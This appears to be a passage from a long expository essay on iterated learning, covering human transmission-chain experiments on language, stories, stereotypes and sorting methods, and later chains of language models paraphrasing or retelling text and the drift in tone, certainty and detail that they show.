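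A natural objection is that students merely imposed the habits of their native language. Kirby and colleagues reply that the students in the two experiments had the same background and the same instructions, yet one set of chains ended with a few broad words and the other with words built from parts. A native language may still affect which words are easy to learn, but it can't explain that difference. The result also limits what the theory can predict from a prior alone. Convergence to the prior assumes that learners see their predecessor's output as it is, and here a filter that no student knew about changed where the chains went. (In a 2015 experiment, Kirby and others let communication between partners do the filter's work.)

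### One word where there were two

A bias toward regularity can be almost impossible to see in a single learner. In *The evolution of frequency distributions*, Reali and Griffiths (2009) showed 30 students six moving objects, ten times each, with one of two invented words every time. For one object the split was three to seven, for another four to six, and so on. The students then chose a word for each object ten times. On average, their choices came close to the proportions they had seen. They chose a word that had appeared three times in ten 3.6 times, and one that had appeared four times 4.7 times. Only six of the 30 gave each object the same word all ten times.

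Reali and Griffiths then ran the same task with ten chains of five students each. By the fourth generation, every object in every chain had just one word.

Chance also removes variety from a chain, as the earlier example of learners estimating a coin's bias showed, but not this fast. Variation can be measured by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of choices that go to the first word. If each learner made ten choices per object, picking words at random in the proportions they had seen, variation would shrink by a tenth in each generation on average. About two-thirds would remain after four generations, whereas none remained in the experiment.

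Their model explains why one generation reveals so little. If a learner has seen a word *x* times in *N*, the best estimate of how often it occurs is

$$\frac{x+\alpha/2}{N+\alpha}$$

where *α* describes the prior. When *α*/2 is below 1, the learner expects one word to dominate. When it is 1, all proportions seem equally likely beforehand, and when it is above 1, the learner expects a fairly even split. The value that best fitted the students was 0.026, a strong expectation that one word would dominate. Yet a learner with that prior who had seen a word three times in ten would estimate its frequency at 30 per cent, and a learner with no preference would estimate it at 33 per cent. Ten observations are enough to hide the difference.

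The two priors lead to different predictions once a word has dropped out. After ten showings without the word, a learner with the first prior gives it a 0.3 per cent chance of appearing next time, while a learner with the second gives it an 8 per cent chance. If learners sample, the word stays absent for the whole next generation 98 per cent of the time with the first prior, but only 52 per cent of the time with the second. The chain ends up regular largely because learners rarely bring back a word that an earlier learner lost.

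This bias doesn't favour either word, so chains can all become regular but keep different words. Comparing only their final words would make the outcome look random.

Reali and Griffiths also compared two models of how learners choose. The model in which learners sample from the posterior gave the next learner's choices an average probability of 0.41, against 0.30 for the model in which they always use their best estimate. People look more like samplers, at least on this task, though the researchers didn't test any models in between.

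Reali and Griffiths tested whether the procedure itself pushes chains to extremes by running ten chains of five people, who watched ten coin flips and then predicted ten more. Most people expect a coin to be fair. The first person in each chain saw nine flips land on one side and one on the other, because the experimenter had secretly swapped in a coin with two heads or two tails. Nine of the ten chains moved back toward an even split, the opposite of what had happened with words. In the tenth, the first person saw nine tails and a head and predicted ten tails. Everyone after that learned from a lopsided sequence and made lopsided predictions too, perhaps because they had decided the coin was biased.

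### What survives in stories

People retelling a story lose most of it, and they lose some parts faster than others. In *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission* (2006), Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar passed two kinds of text along several chains. One was gossip, meaning information about intense relationships between other people, and the other was equivalent material about a single person's behaviour or the physical environment. People passed on more of the gossip, and more accurately. A second experiment used equally coherent texts and gave the same result. In that experiment, material about everyday social dealings survived as well as gossip did, so the advantage seems to belong to social content in general.

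*Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (2021) also found no significant difference between gossip and basic social interactions. Negative emotional content had one of the largest advantages in its stories, and information relevant to survival also had an advantage, but positive emotional content had no such advantage.

Selective loss of this kind can distort a story even if nobody adds anything. Suppose that half of a story's details are negative and half are neutral, and that each reteller keeps 70 per cent of the negative details but only 50 per cent of the neutral ones. After four retellings, 24 per cent of the negative details and 6 per cent of the neutral ones are left, so the story is about four-fifths negative.

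Some strange material survives, so familiarity alone does not predict what a chain will keep. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment by Barrett and Nyhof in which things that broke a few basic expectations survived better than ordinary or merely unusual things. A ghost, for instance, has human intentions but can pass through walls. Other research found that too many such violations made a story harder to remember. Bartlett's story may have contained too many violations for his readers to remember. A violation also stands out only to people who already hold the expectation it breaks.

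In *Many Mickles Make a Muckle*, Dallimore, Smith and colleagues (2024) isolated distortion by keeping the amount of material fixed. Students saw photographs of eight women and eight men, each with six personality traits: two stereotypically feminine, two stereotypically masculine and two neutral. Women and men as groups began with identical traits. After seeing each face three times, the students had to pick its six traits from a list of 48, so the material could not get shorter. Their picks became the next person's training material.

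Each of the first three experiments had 16 chains of four students. In the first, the people in the photographs belonged to teams without descriptive names. In the second, the teams had invented names that sounded feminine, such as "community outreach team", and in the third, the teams had names that sounded masculine, such as "mobility analyst team". The table shows the average share of traits that fitted the stereotype for the person's sex and the average share that went against it.

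| Team names | Fitting, generation 1 | Fitting, generation 4 | Against, generation 1 | Against, generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 39% | 36% | 36% |
| Feminine-sounding | 36% | 41% | 34% | 29% |
| Masculine-sounding | 36% | 44% | 32% | 27% |

In the first experiment, stereotypical traits became more common, but at the end they were not significantly more common than traits that went against the stereotype. The researchers introduced the team names because they thought the bias had been too weak to show, and the predicted gap then appeared with both kinds of name. They had not registered their predictions in advance, so the agreement between the second and third experiments is more important than either result alone. The gap was not significant after one generation in any of the three experiments, so here too the bias became detectable only along a chain.

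Dallimore and colleagues also found this without asking anyone to communicate. In conversation, people may repeat stereotypes because they expect listeners to accept them, but these students were only trying to remember and didn't know anyone would learn from their answers.

### Memory limits and made-up tasks

Poor memory could explain many of these results. Someone who has to learn 14 invented words in one session will forget several, and can make up for it by using the remaining words more often. Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, showed that memory limits alone can produce language-like structure. They used 15 meaningless strings of consonants. *The language faculty that wasn't* describes the procedure. People typed in each string several times, then recalled strings until they had produced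 15 different ones, which went to the next of ten people in the chain. Between people, the researchers replaced the letters with others, so that keyboard positions and accidental acronyms would not matter. The strings still developed statistical patterns like those of language. Cornish and colleagues attribute this to the way people remember sequences in chunks, which are groups of items stored as a unit.

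Reali and Griffiths also take seriously the possibility that limited working memory produced the bias towards regularisation in their own results. That would fit the findings that children regularise more than adults, and that adults regularise more in some complex tasks.

One fair answer is that none of this contradicts the theory, because Griffiths and Kalish count memory limits as part of the prior. But under that definition, the end of a chain shows what learners find easy, and we can't infer from it what they believe.

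*Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning* (Griffiths, Christian and Kalish, 2006) gives a better answer, because its experiment removed the need to remember. It used drawings of amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small. A "species" consisted of any four of the eight resulting kinds. People saw two members of a species and chose which of the 15 possible species they came from, with the examples and options on the screen. The computer then drew two new examples from the chosen species, and so on for ten rounds. Each chain therefore consisted of one person's choices, and each person completed six chains, each starting from a different type of species.

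Of the 70 possible species, only six depend on a single feature, such as having a round nucleus. Someone choosing at random would pick one of these six about 9 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated that people gave the six 69 per cent of the prior probability, and the chains soon approached that level wherever they had started. When people saw three examples, which left only five options, the estimate was 65 per cent. People's order of preference largely matched earlier findings on which categories are easy to learn.

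The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers excluded 48 of the 117 participants from the analysis of the two-example version because their choices looked random. They also estimated the prior from the same choices that the model then had to match. And a person who answers sixty linked questions may fall into a habit. Still, forgetting the examples can't explain why these chains converged.

I think the two explanations are less opposed than they look, because learners' expectations can fill the gaps that forgetting leaves. Poor memory explains why a student can't reproduce a falling line exactly, but not why the student replaces it with a rising one. If learners could consult the original while writing, they would have fewer gaps to fill and the material would probably change more slowly along the chain, but their expectations would still matter wherever the evidence allowed more than one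 answer.

Laboratory tasks also make people fill gaps that might not arise in ordinary life. The students in the language experiment had to name pictures whose names they had never seen, and those in the stereotype experiment had to choose six traits even if they remembered only two. Outside the laboratory, people can say nothing when they have forgotten something or don't think it's worth repeating. *From Storytelling to Facebook* (2022) distinguishes remembering and reproducing material from choosing to pass it on, and points out that a standard chain involves only the former. So these experiments are a better guide to what happens when somebody must produce a copy than to what people choose to spread.

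### How much a few short chains can show

People in the same chain are not independent of one another, so these experiments have fewer independent observations than participants. The 288 students who learned about bars provide 32 observations, and the 80 participants who learned alien languages provide eight.

That is often enough to establish a direction. Of the 24 chains that started away from the rising line, 20 reached it. If each chain counts as one trial, the 95 per cent interval for the chance of reaching the line is roughly 64 to 93 per cent, so most chains from a similar group of students would very probably do the same. But the interval is much too wide to estimate the falling line's prior weight, and Kalish and his co-workers wrote that mapping the long-run proportions would take far more data.

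With four chains, an apparent direction of drift can be a coincidence. If each plain-transmission chain had dropped one of the three features at random, all four would have dropped the same one about one time in 27. Some chains lost more than one feature, which makes a coincidence more likely. The loss of colour fits other evidence that people expect words to refer to shapes, but it would be weak evidence by itself.

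Short chains are a separate problem, which running more of them would not solve. The stereotype chains stopped after four generations, when the share of stereotypical traits was still rising in the first experiment, so nobody knows where it would have levelled off. The bar chains ran for nine generations, and two of the eight that began with a falling line still had one at the end. The falling line may not have been stable even in those two. If every learner had a 14 per cent chance of abandoning it for good, about a quarter of chains would still keep it for nine generations, but only about one in a hundred would keep it for thirty.

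## What keeps a chain from drifting?

Human culture improves as innovations accumulate over generations, and according to *Cumulative Culture*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it ends up with things that no single person could have invented. A chain that always returned to its learners' prior could never have produced calculus, for example. The proof of convergence leaves out much of what makes cumulative improvement possible. Its learners never have to use what they learn, they see nothing of the world except their predecessor's output, and they can't choose whom to learn from. Changing any of these conditions can slow drift, stop it or redirect it.

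### Having to be understood

The alien languages in the plain chains lost most of their words because nobody needed the words for anything. Suppose a listener who knows such a language perfectly has to identify the picture a speaker means, and guesses when several pictures share a word. If all 27 pictures come up equally often, the listener's success rate is the number of different words divided by 27. By the last generation, this rate would average 15 per cent in the plain chains and 59 per cent in the filtered ones.

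*Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) replaced the artificial filter with actual communication. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) describe the experiment's two conditions. In one, pairs of people used a language to communicate and a new pair then learned it from them. These chains developed words made of reusable parts. In the other, the same pair kept communicating over many rounds, with no newcomers to learn the language, and ended up with a separate, unrelated label for each item.

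Two pressures explain the difference. Learning favours languages with a short description, and the language with the shortest description uses a single word for everything. Kirby and colleagues call this a degenerate language. Communication favours languages that keep meanings apart. A pair who never have to teach anyone can keep meanings apart with a long list of labels, because they have time to memorise it. Words made of parts satisfy both pressures. Simulations with rational learners gave the same result, and Kirby and colleagues showed that the balance between the pressures depends on the social setting.

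The need to be understood protects distinctions that speakers have to make. It does little to preserve any particular word, and it should not preserve a distinction that never affects whether a listener understands. If the partners never had to tell a red object from a blue one, there would be no reason to expect colour words to survive better than they did in the plain chains.

### Evidence from outside the chain

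In Griffiths and Kalish's model, a language specifies which words go with which objects but nothing about which objects exist. Looking at the world therefore can't favour one language over another. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, dropped that assumption. If learners expect words to match the natural groupings of things, then seeing a set of objects *x* changes the probability of a language *h* from *P(h)* to *P(h | x)* before anyone has spoken. The chain then settles at approximately

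$$\pi(h)=\sum_x P(h \mid x)\,Q(x)$$

where *Q(x)* is the probability of meeting those objects. This is what someone would believe, on average, after looking at the world and hearing nobody speak. The approximation requires each learner to see a representative sample of objects. If learners see no objects, the formula gives the prior again.

The experiment used 36 squares that varied in size and in brightness from black to white. In the control condition, both features varied in even steps. The size condition had a gap between small and large squares, and the colour condition had a gap between dark and light squares. Each condition had two chains, and every chain started with 36 random three-letter words and ran for 20 people.

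All the chains lost most of their words early on. Those in the size condition then settled on words that mostly divided the squares by size, and those in the colour condition on words that mostly divided them by brightness. Perfors and Navarro measured the match with an index that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. The size languages scored 0.70 against a division by size and 0.08 against one by brightness. The colour languages scored 0.70 for brightness and 0.07 for size, and the control languages were close to zero on both. But each condition had only two chains. If each of the four chains in the two gapped conditions had been equally likely to settle on either feature, all four would have matched their condition one time in 16.

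By this formula, though, a chain does no better than a single observer. *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet* (Beppu and Griffiths, 2009) reports the same result, both mathematically and in an experiment where people had to learn how one quantity depends on another. Learners at the end of a chain, who saw a mixture of real data and examples from the previous person, did no better than people who saw only the real data. Knowledge accumulated when each learner instead received the previous learner's beliefs, including how plausible each hypothesis was.

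To see why, suppose B is true in the two-hypothesis chain, so the world produces *b* nine times in ten, but every learner still starts with a prior of 0.8 for A.

| What each learner receives | How often learners hold B |
|---|---|
| One example from the teacher | 20% in the long run |
| One observation of the world | 63% |
| One of each, treated alike | 57% in the long run |
| The teacher's full beliefs and one observation of the world | 97% by the fifth learner, approaching 100% |

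The prior has already influenced the hypothesis behind a teacher's example, so learners who treat the example as another fact about the world count the prior again. In this case they do slightly worse than they would alone. (The formula above would give 63 per cent instead of 57, because a single observation is not a representative sample.) If each learner passes on its full beliefs instead, the fifth is in the same position as one person who has made five observations, and the prior counts only once.

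People cannot pass on their full beliefs, however. In *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014) tested an intermediate case. They asked 927 people to work out which of eight blocks were "blickets". Each person saw two, four or six of the blocks on a machine that usually lit up for a blicket, and received the previous person's sorting of all eight, but not how confident that person had been. In the chains where people saw two blocks, those in generations two to six made fewer errors than the first person. Accuracy then mostly levelled off before people had learned the harder categories, as the researchers' model had predicted.

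In *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, Bryson (2010) objects to the stronger claim that accumulation requires people to communicate beliefs about hypotheses. If it did, our ancestors could never have accumulated the ability to communicate such beliefs. Bryson also points out that simulated languages become more structured along a chain even though learners never describe beliefs to each other. The objection is fair, but those languages become easier to learn, which differs from becoming more accurate about the world.

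### How much of a belief gets through

A learner can pass on anything from a bare example to a full statement of its belief, and *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) measures this range in bits. Its simulated learners estimate the probabilities of three outcomes, which are really 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A learner's belief consists of a count for each outcome, and the first learner starts with every count at one. Each learner makes one observation, adds one to the count for that outcome, then sends its counts to the next learner through a channel with limited capacity. Identifying any belief exactly would take about 13 bits.

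After 20 generations, the results depended on capacity as follows:

- Below about 7 bits, later learners did worse than the first, who had learned from nobody.
- Between about 7.5 and 10 bits, accuracy typically fell for a few generations, recovered and then levelled off.
- Above about 10 bits, learners improved steadily and did almost as well as with perfect communication.

Low capacity does harm by making learners falsely confident. When the channel has no capacity, every learner receives the same message, usually counts of four, four and four. Those counts are equivalent to nine observations that nobody made, spread evenly over the outcomes. An untaught learner who sees the most common outcome once would estimate its probability at 2/4, or 50 per cent. A learner who has also received the message would estimate it at 5/13, or 38 per cent, which is further from the true 70 per cent.

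Sending a little more information can make learners do worse. In the twentieth generation, they did better with no bits than with two or three, and extra capacity began to help only at around 5 bits. Performance then rises steeply, so a fraction of a bit can determine whether knowledge accumulates or stalls. In the middle range, the channel transmits some beliefs intact but almost always garbles others, and a chain stalls if it needs the garbled ones for further progress.

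Prystawski and colleagues used channels that minimised the average distortion for their capacity, so careless encoding doesn't explain why later learners could do worse than the first generation. But they calculated that average as if every possible belief were equally likely to be sent, and learners had to take each message at face value. A learner who could recognise and ignore a useless message would do no worse than the first generation. Letting learners choose successful members of the previous generation as teachers partly made up for a low-capacity channel.

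### Choosing whom to copy

Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, tested that kind of choice with 3,450 people. Each participant saw six images with a hidden order and had to sort them by comparing two at a time. If a pair was in the wrong order, the images swapped places. Participants earned more for using fewer comparisons and left a demonstration and description of their method for the next generation.

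Each of the 20 populations had 12 generations of 15 people. Everyone after the first generation could choose up to three demonstrators from a sample of eight, but only those in half of the populations could see how well each demonstrator had done. The populations came in pairs that shared a first generation, so any difference between the two had to arise later.

Most of the methods that the researchers could identify were selection sort or gnome sort. Selection sort compares all 15 possible pairs in a fixed order. It is easy to describe and always works. Gnome sort compares neighbouring images and keeps moving one along until a pair fails to swap, then returns to where that sweep began. It can finish in as few as five comparisons, but each step depends on the last result, so it is harder to explain and follow. Of the 150 people in the first generation, 26 used selection sort and 20 used gnome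 sort.

By the last four generations, selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations where scores were hidden. Gnome sort dominated eight of the ten where scores were visible, and more than half of all participants were using it by the end. Average scores rose from 0.33 in the first generation to 0.43 in the last four when scores were hidden, and to 0.51 when they were visible. In a follow-up, people worked alone for 52 trials, the equivalent of four generations. They did better than the populations with hidden scores, where participants couldn't use scores to choose whom to copy, but worse than the populations with visible ones.

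When people could see scores, more of them learned from high performers, which made up for the learners who failed to pick up gnome sort. Seeing the scores didn't make the method easier to learn. About 65 per cent of people who learned from a high performer failed to become one, so each high performer needs to teach nearly three people to leave one successor, unless others rediscover the method for themselves.

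In the populations with hidden scores, learners couldn't tell which demonstrators were good. A misleading score could be worse than a hidden one, because learners would then pick the wrong demonstrators and spread their methods faster. Developers who filter a model's training data for quality depend on the same selection mechanism, and on a score that measures what they care about.

### Several teachers at once

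A learner with several teachers can also compare them with one another. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, modelled an infinitely large population with two grammars, in which speakers use the wrong form 5 per cent of the time and learners sample one grammar from their posterior. If each utterance may come from a different speaker, learners favour the majority grammar more strongly than in proportion to its share of the utterances. Before accounting for the prior, two utterances that fit one grammar and one that fits the other make the first grammar 19 times as likely as the second.

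This can protect a grammar that the prior disfavours. Suppose everyone starts with a grammar to which learners give a prior of 0.4, while its rival has 0.6. Smith's equations then give these long-run results:

| What each learner hears | Share of the population that still uses the original |
|---|---|
| Three utterances from one speaker | 40% |
| Two utterances, each from a different speaker | 18% |
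| Three utterances, each from a different speaker | 97% |

When each learner learns from one speaker, the population converges to the prior, as before. With three speakers, the few people who have switched to the rival are usually outnumbered in any learner's sample, so the original survives indefinitely. With two, the sample is often split evenly, and the learner's prior breaks the tie in favour of the rival. As the rival spreads, more samples contain it, and the original ends up rarer than with one speaker.

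With three speakers, the original language keeps its majority only if it starts with more than about 55 per cent of the population; below that, the rival takes over. In a larger model with 27 languages, Smith found that a single language could dominate only if learners heard at least about twice as many utterances as there were meanings to express. Some languages with a fairly high prior also became rarer than those with the lowest, so the final shares didn't show which languages the learners preferred.

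Smith's learners have to settle on one grammar, and they assume that all speakers use the same one. Smith suggests that more sophisticated learners, who allowed for speakers with different grammars, might converge to the prior after all. Following the majority also corrects only the mistakes that teachers make independently, because a mistake they all make becomes the majority form.

### More training data for each generation

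When every learner in a chain of sampling learners gets the same amount of data, increasing that amount slows the chain's drift but doesn't change where it ends up. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) studied what happens when the amount keeps growing from one learner to the next. They imagine a chain of English speakers, each teaching the next one to speak Quenya, a language J. R. R. Tolkien invented. If the lessons have a fixed length, the speakers eventually learn just English.

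They proved that very slow growth is enough to prevent this. Suppose there are *n* possible hypotheses, the original has a prior of *p*<sub>1</sub>, and learner number *t* receives

$$m_t=\frac{4}{d_1^2}\,\ln\frac{nt}{\varepsilon\,p_1}$$

independent examples from the learner before. Then every learner, however late in the chain, holds the original hypothesis with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The number *d*<sub>1</sub> measures how far the original is from its nearest rival. If the original produces each possible example *i* with probability *a<sub>i</sub>* and the rival with probability *b<sub>i</sub>*, then

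$$d_1^2=1-\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{a_i b_i}\Big)^2$$

which is 0 if the two always behave alike and 1 if they never produce the same example.

In the two-hypothesis chain, *d*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> is 0.64. The formula gives numbers of observations that are sufficient to keep B, which has a prior of 0.2, at 90 per cent or more forever: 29 for the first learner, 44 for the tenth, 58 for the hundredth and 72 for the thousandth. Fewer would probably be enough.

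This slow growth is enough because the risk of losing the original in one generation falls exponentially as the number of examples rises. If the number stays constant, the risk is the same in every generation and the total grows without limit. Under Chazelle and Wang's schedule, the risk in generation *t* is at most proportional to 1/*t*², so the total stays bounded, since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

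A constant number of observations per learner may still preserve B for long enough in practice. By the same bound, if every learner made 29 observations, the chance of losing B would stay below 10 per cent for at least a thousand generations.

The guarantee requires a finite list of distinct hypotheses, a shared prior that gives the original some probability, and learners who know how each hypothesis produces data. Learners need many more examples if they have to estimate a quantity that can take any value. In the bell-curve version of that problem, Chazelle and Wang's schedule grows roughly in proportion to *t* instead of its logarithm, although letting learners pick their teachers at random makes the growth roughly logarithmic again. Learners also need more examples if a rival hypothesis is nearly identical to the original. If *d*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> were 0.01 instead of 0.64, every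 learner would need 64 times as many. Chazelle and Wang prove that a schedule independent of this distance exists for learners who only need to stay close to the original.

More data can't undo a loss that has already happened. If an early learner adopts A by mistake, training later learners on plenty of data will preserve A as faithfully as it would have preserved the original.

### Keeping the original or keeping what works

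Ample data and a majority of teachers preserve whatever was there first, so a pointless convention would survive as well as a useful rule. The need to communicate, evidence from the world and selection by score instead preserve a result, such as a listener picking the right picture, words matching the groupings of objects, or someone sorting six images in fewer steps. In that case, anything that achieves the result equally well can replace the original.

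When each learner can pass a lot of information to the next but nothing new comes in, the first learner's beliefs travel down the chain almost unchanged. If each learner also observes the world, more accurate beliefs gradually replace the original ones.

When a chain passes on knowledge, losing the original is often an improvement. Only 20 of the 150 people who started Thompson and colleagues' populations used gnome sort, and the first generation's mix of methods was not worth preserving. But people may value the first system in a chain for something that no score or observation can check, such as its judgement of how much risk a transit system should accept for a given saving. The brakes on drift that depend on results don't directly protect that judgement, so it can drift even as the chain gets steadily better at its task.

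## What happens when language models pass text to one another?

A person retelling a story works from memory, but a language model rewriting one has the whole text in its prompt, so chains of prompted models show how much drift remains without forgetting. These experiments involve no training. At each step, a fresh copy of a model receives an instruction and the previous copy's text, and writes a new version for the next copy.

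### Human materials, retold by ChatGPT

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT-3 (the version available in January 2023) materials from five earlier studies of people. They preregistered their predictions. They asked the model for a shorter summary and allowed it to omit information. Each experiment had five chains of three steps.

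In all five, the model favoured the kinds of content that people had favoured:

| Material | What survived better | Average advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A wife prepares a dinner party for her husband's boss | Details that fit gender stereotypes, over those that don't | 6 |
| A girl flies to Australia | Negative events, over positive ones | 12 |
| A student's day | Social information, over non-social | 32 |
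| Reports on consumer products | Possible threats, over other statements | 52 |
| Two invented creation myths | Negative, social and biologically strange content, over the rest | 8 |

The model also changed some of what it kept. In the story about the flight, a man takes an old woman's bag, and he could be helping her or robbing her. Along the chains, such ambiguous details mostly became negative, as they had with people.

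ChatGPT differed from people in two ways. It kept gossip better than other social information, whereas people kept both equally well. It also favoured stereotypical details from the first step, while in the original human chains, details that went against the stereotype had an early advantage. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the model picked up its biases from its training text, which people with the same biases had written and passed on. That is plausible, but they didn't examine the training text.

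Most of the change came in the first step, and the story was nearly stable after that. A single summary was enough to reveal these biases, so the chain added little. The prompt may be partly responsible, because a text that is already short has less to cut. The five experiments agree, but the evidence is still narrow. Repeating a chain five times shows how much one model's output varies by chance, but not whether the result would hold for other stories. The stereotype result, for example, comes from a single story about a dinner party, and the researchers tried only one prompt.

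### Measuring an attractor

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains. They used six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The task was to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. The 20 starting texts were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. They ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of model, task and starting text, for a total of 1,800 chains.

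Software scored every text on four properties. Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, was scored from 0 to 1, and positivity from −1 to 1. Difficulty was the estimated years of schooling a reader would need, and length was the number of characters.

To find out where the chains were heading, the researchers plotted each text's value after 50 steps against its starting value and fitted a straight line:

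$$\text{final value} = I + s \times \text{starting value}$$

The intercept *I* is the final value that the line predicts for a text that starts at zero. The slope *s* is the share of the starting differences that survives. The attractor is the value that a chain would leave unchanged. Setting the final and starting values equal gives

$$\text{position} = \frac{I}{1-s}, \qquad \text{strength} = 1-s$$

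Suppose texts that take 10 years of schooling to read end up needing 14 after 50 steps, and texts that take 20 years end up needing 16. The starting difference of 10 years has shrunk to 2, so *s* is 2/10, or 0.2, and *I* is 14 − 0.2 × 10, or 12. The attractor's strength is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, and its position is 12/0.8, or 15 years. Another 50 steps would take the two groups to 14.8 and 15.2 years.

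This formula is of the same kind as the one for the two-hypothesis chain, in which 0.532 of the distance to the end point remained after each generation, but here *s* covers 50 steps. If the pull were steady, a slope of 0.2 would mean that a text covered only about 3 per cent of the remaining distance at each step. Strengths from chains of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

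All 72 combinations of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. An attractor's strength is more informative than its existence, because the formula gives an attractor for any slope between −1 and 1. A chain that kept 95 per cent of the starting differences after 50 steps would qualify, with a strength of 0.05.

A straight line also allows only one attractor, but with both Llama models, positivity ended up in two clusters. If half the texts finished at 0.9 and half at −0.9, whatever their starting values, the line would put the attractor at 0, where no text had finished. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated paraphrasing can also settle into a cycle, in which the text keeps returning to earlier forms. To check the method, Perez and colleagues predicted the texts' properties at step 50 from only the first ten steps, and judged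 by eye that the predictions fitted well.

Looser tasks produced stronger attractors. Continuing a text produced the strongest, and rephrasing the weakest. Another experiment varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed and gave the same result. This makes sense because a model that continues a text passes on only its new writing, so the next copy of the model doesn't receive the original text.

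Toxicity had stronger attractors than length and the other two properties. It soon fell to nearly zero, whatever the starting text. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral tended to lengthen them.

Training models to follow instructions also moved the attractors. The researchers compared two models with versions that lacked this training, and found that it lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for difficulty. It also seemed to strengthen the pull toward low toxicity and weaken the pull on difficulty.

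For most combinations, the distribution of values after many steps differed significantly from the distribution after one. The ranking of models could also change, so a single response from each may not show which will be less toxic in a long chain. When the task was to write something inspired by the text, Mistral's first versions were less toxic than the smaller Llama's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's.

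### How much comes from the instruction

Perez and colleagues also reworded each instruction without changing what it asked for, and the results stayed much the same. Changing the request itself can have a larger effect. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, repeats several published experiments without features that might have produced the results by themselves. One is a telephone game with a chain of 15 agents. The original prompt told each agent to pass the message on "as accurately as possible".

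The replication used GPT-3.5, with 20 starting messages and five runs of each. It compared the original prompt with one that didn't mention accuracy and one that asked for as much inaccuracy as possible. A program tracked how close each message stayed in meaning to the starting message.

Without the request for accuracy, the meaning changed significantly faster, so the high fidelity in the original experiment came partly from the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* also reports no significant difference between the neutral prompt and the one that asked for inaccuracy, but this result is much less convincing. The *p*-value was 0.079, just short of significance. If the two reported coefficients are on the same scale, the estimated difference was also four times as large as the significant one (0.044 against 0.011), though far less precise. The result therefore doesn't show that a model given no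 instruction about accuracy distorts a message as badly as one told to distort it.

A model may also recognise the experiment. Across the 576 simulations, six recent models correctly identified what the researchers were studying in 65 per cent of cases. A model that recognises a telephone game may garble the message because messages in that game usually get garbled. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such chains as a substitute for human society. It matters less for studying what models do to text, because a working system also needs an instruction, and whoever writes it helps decide which way the text drifts.

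### Chains of newer models

All the models discussed so far date from 2024 or earlier. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used Gemini 3.0 Flash and ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each starting text. At every step, they instructed the model to share the important parts of the information with the next AI agent.

One text was a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries, in which the researchers tracked 26 details. The number of details fell quickly over the first 20 steps and then levelled off. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 remained, in about 50 words. The name of the city always survived. Half the hedges disappeared within a single step, and quotations lasted little longer, so a reader of the final version would have little idea how sure anyone was about the budget.

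Differences in certainty nearly disappeared as well. Ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners initially ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact", and scored from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. All ten moved to around 4.4. The gap between the five more hedged versions and the five more assertive ones shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25. On Perez and colleagues' measure, that is a slope of about 0.08 and a strength of 0.92 over 100 steps.

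Emotion was less orderly. Five versions of a post about a new job differed in emotional intensity, which another model rated from 1 to 7:

| Version of the post | Intensity at the start | Intensity after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Low | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Medium | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| High | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Very high | 6.8 | 3.7 |

Every version became calmer, but the second most intense post ended up calmer than one that had started two levels below it. A straight line fitted to these points would not show this change in order.

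Another set of posts varied in the type of emotion. Anxiety, anger and joy each remained the main emotion after 100 steps in about nine in ten chains or more. Disgust remained the main emotion in only 4 per cent, and most of the disgusted posts became hopeful or anxious. Ghafouri and Ferrara then changed the instruction for one final step, telling the model to share the text with a human reader. Before that step, 96 per cent of the anxious posts were still mainly anxious. Afterwards only 27 per cent were, and most of the others had become hopeful.

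The negative posts became less negative here, but this may not conflict with ChatGPT-3's bias toward bad news, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which details survived, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara rated the tone of a whole text. The models, prompts and stories also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether newer models have lost that bias.

Other chains gave different results for certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then paraphrase their own output, for five steps in all. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original. Its ratings agreed with the human consensus better than the average individual rater's did.

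Nearly all the change in the scientific sentences came in the first step, as it had with ChatGPT-3. The medical sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 per cent of them more certain after one step and 40 per cent after five. If each step had independently changed a fifth of the sentences not yet made more certain, the figure after five would have been 67 per cent, so some sentences may resist the change, or later steps may reverse it. The share that became less certain stayed roughly flat. The radiology reports contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per word, which gave the models more to remove, but the researchers couldn't establish that this was the cause.

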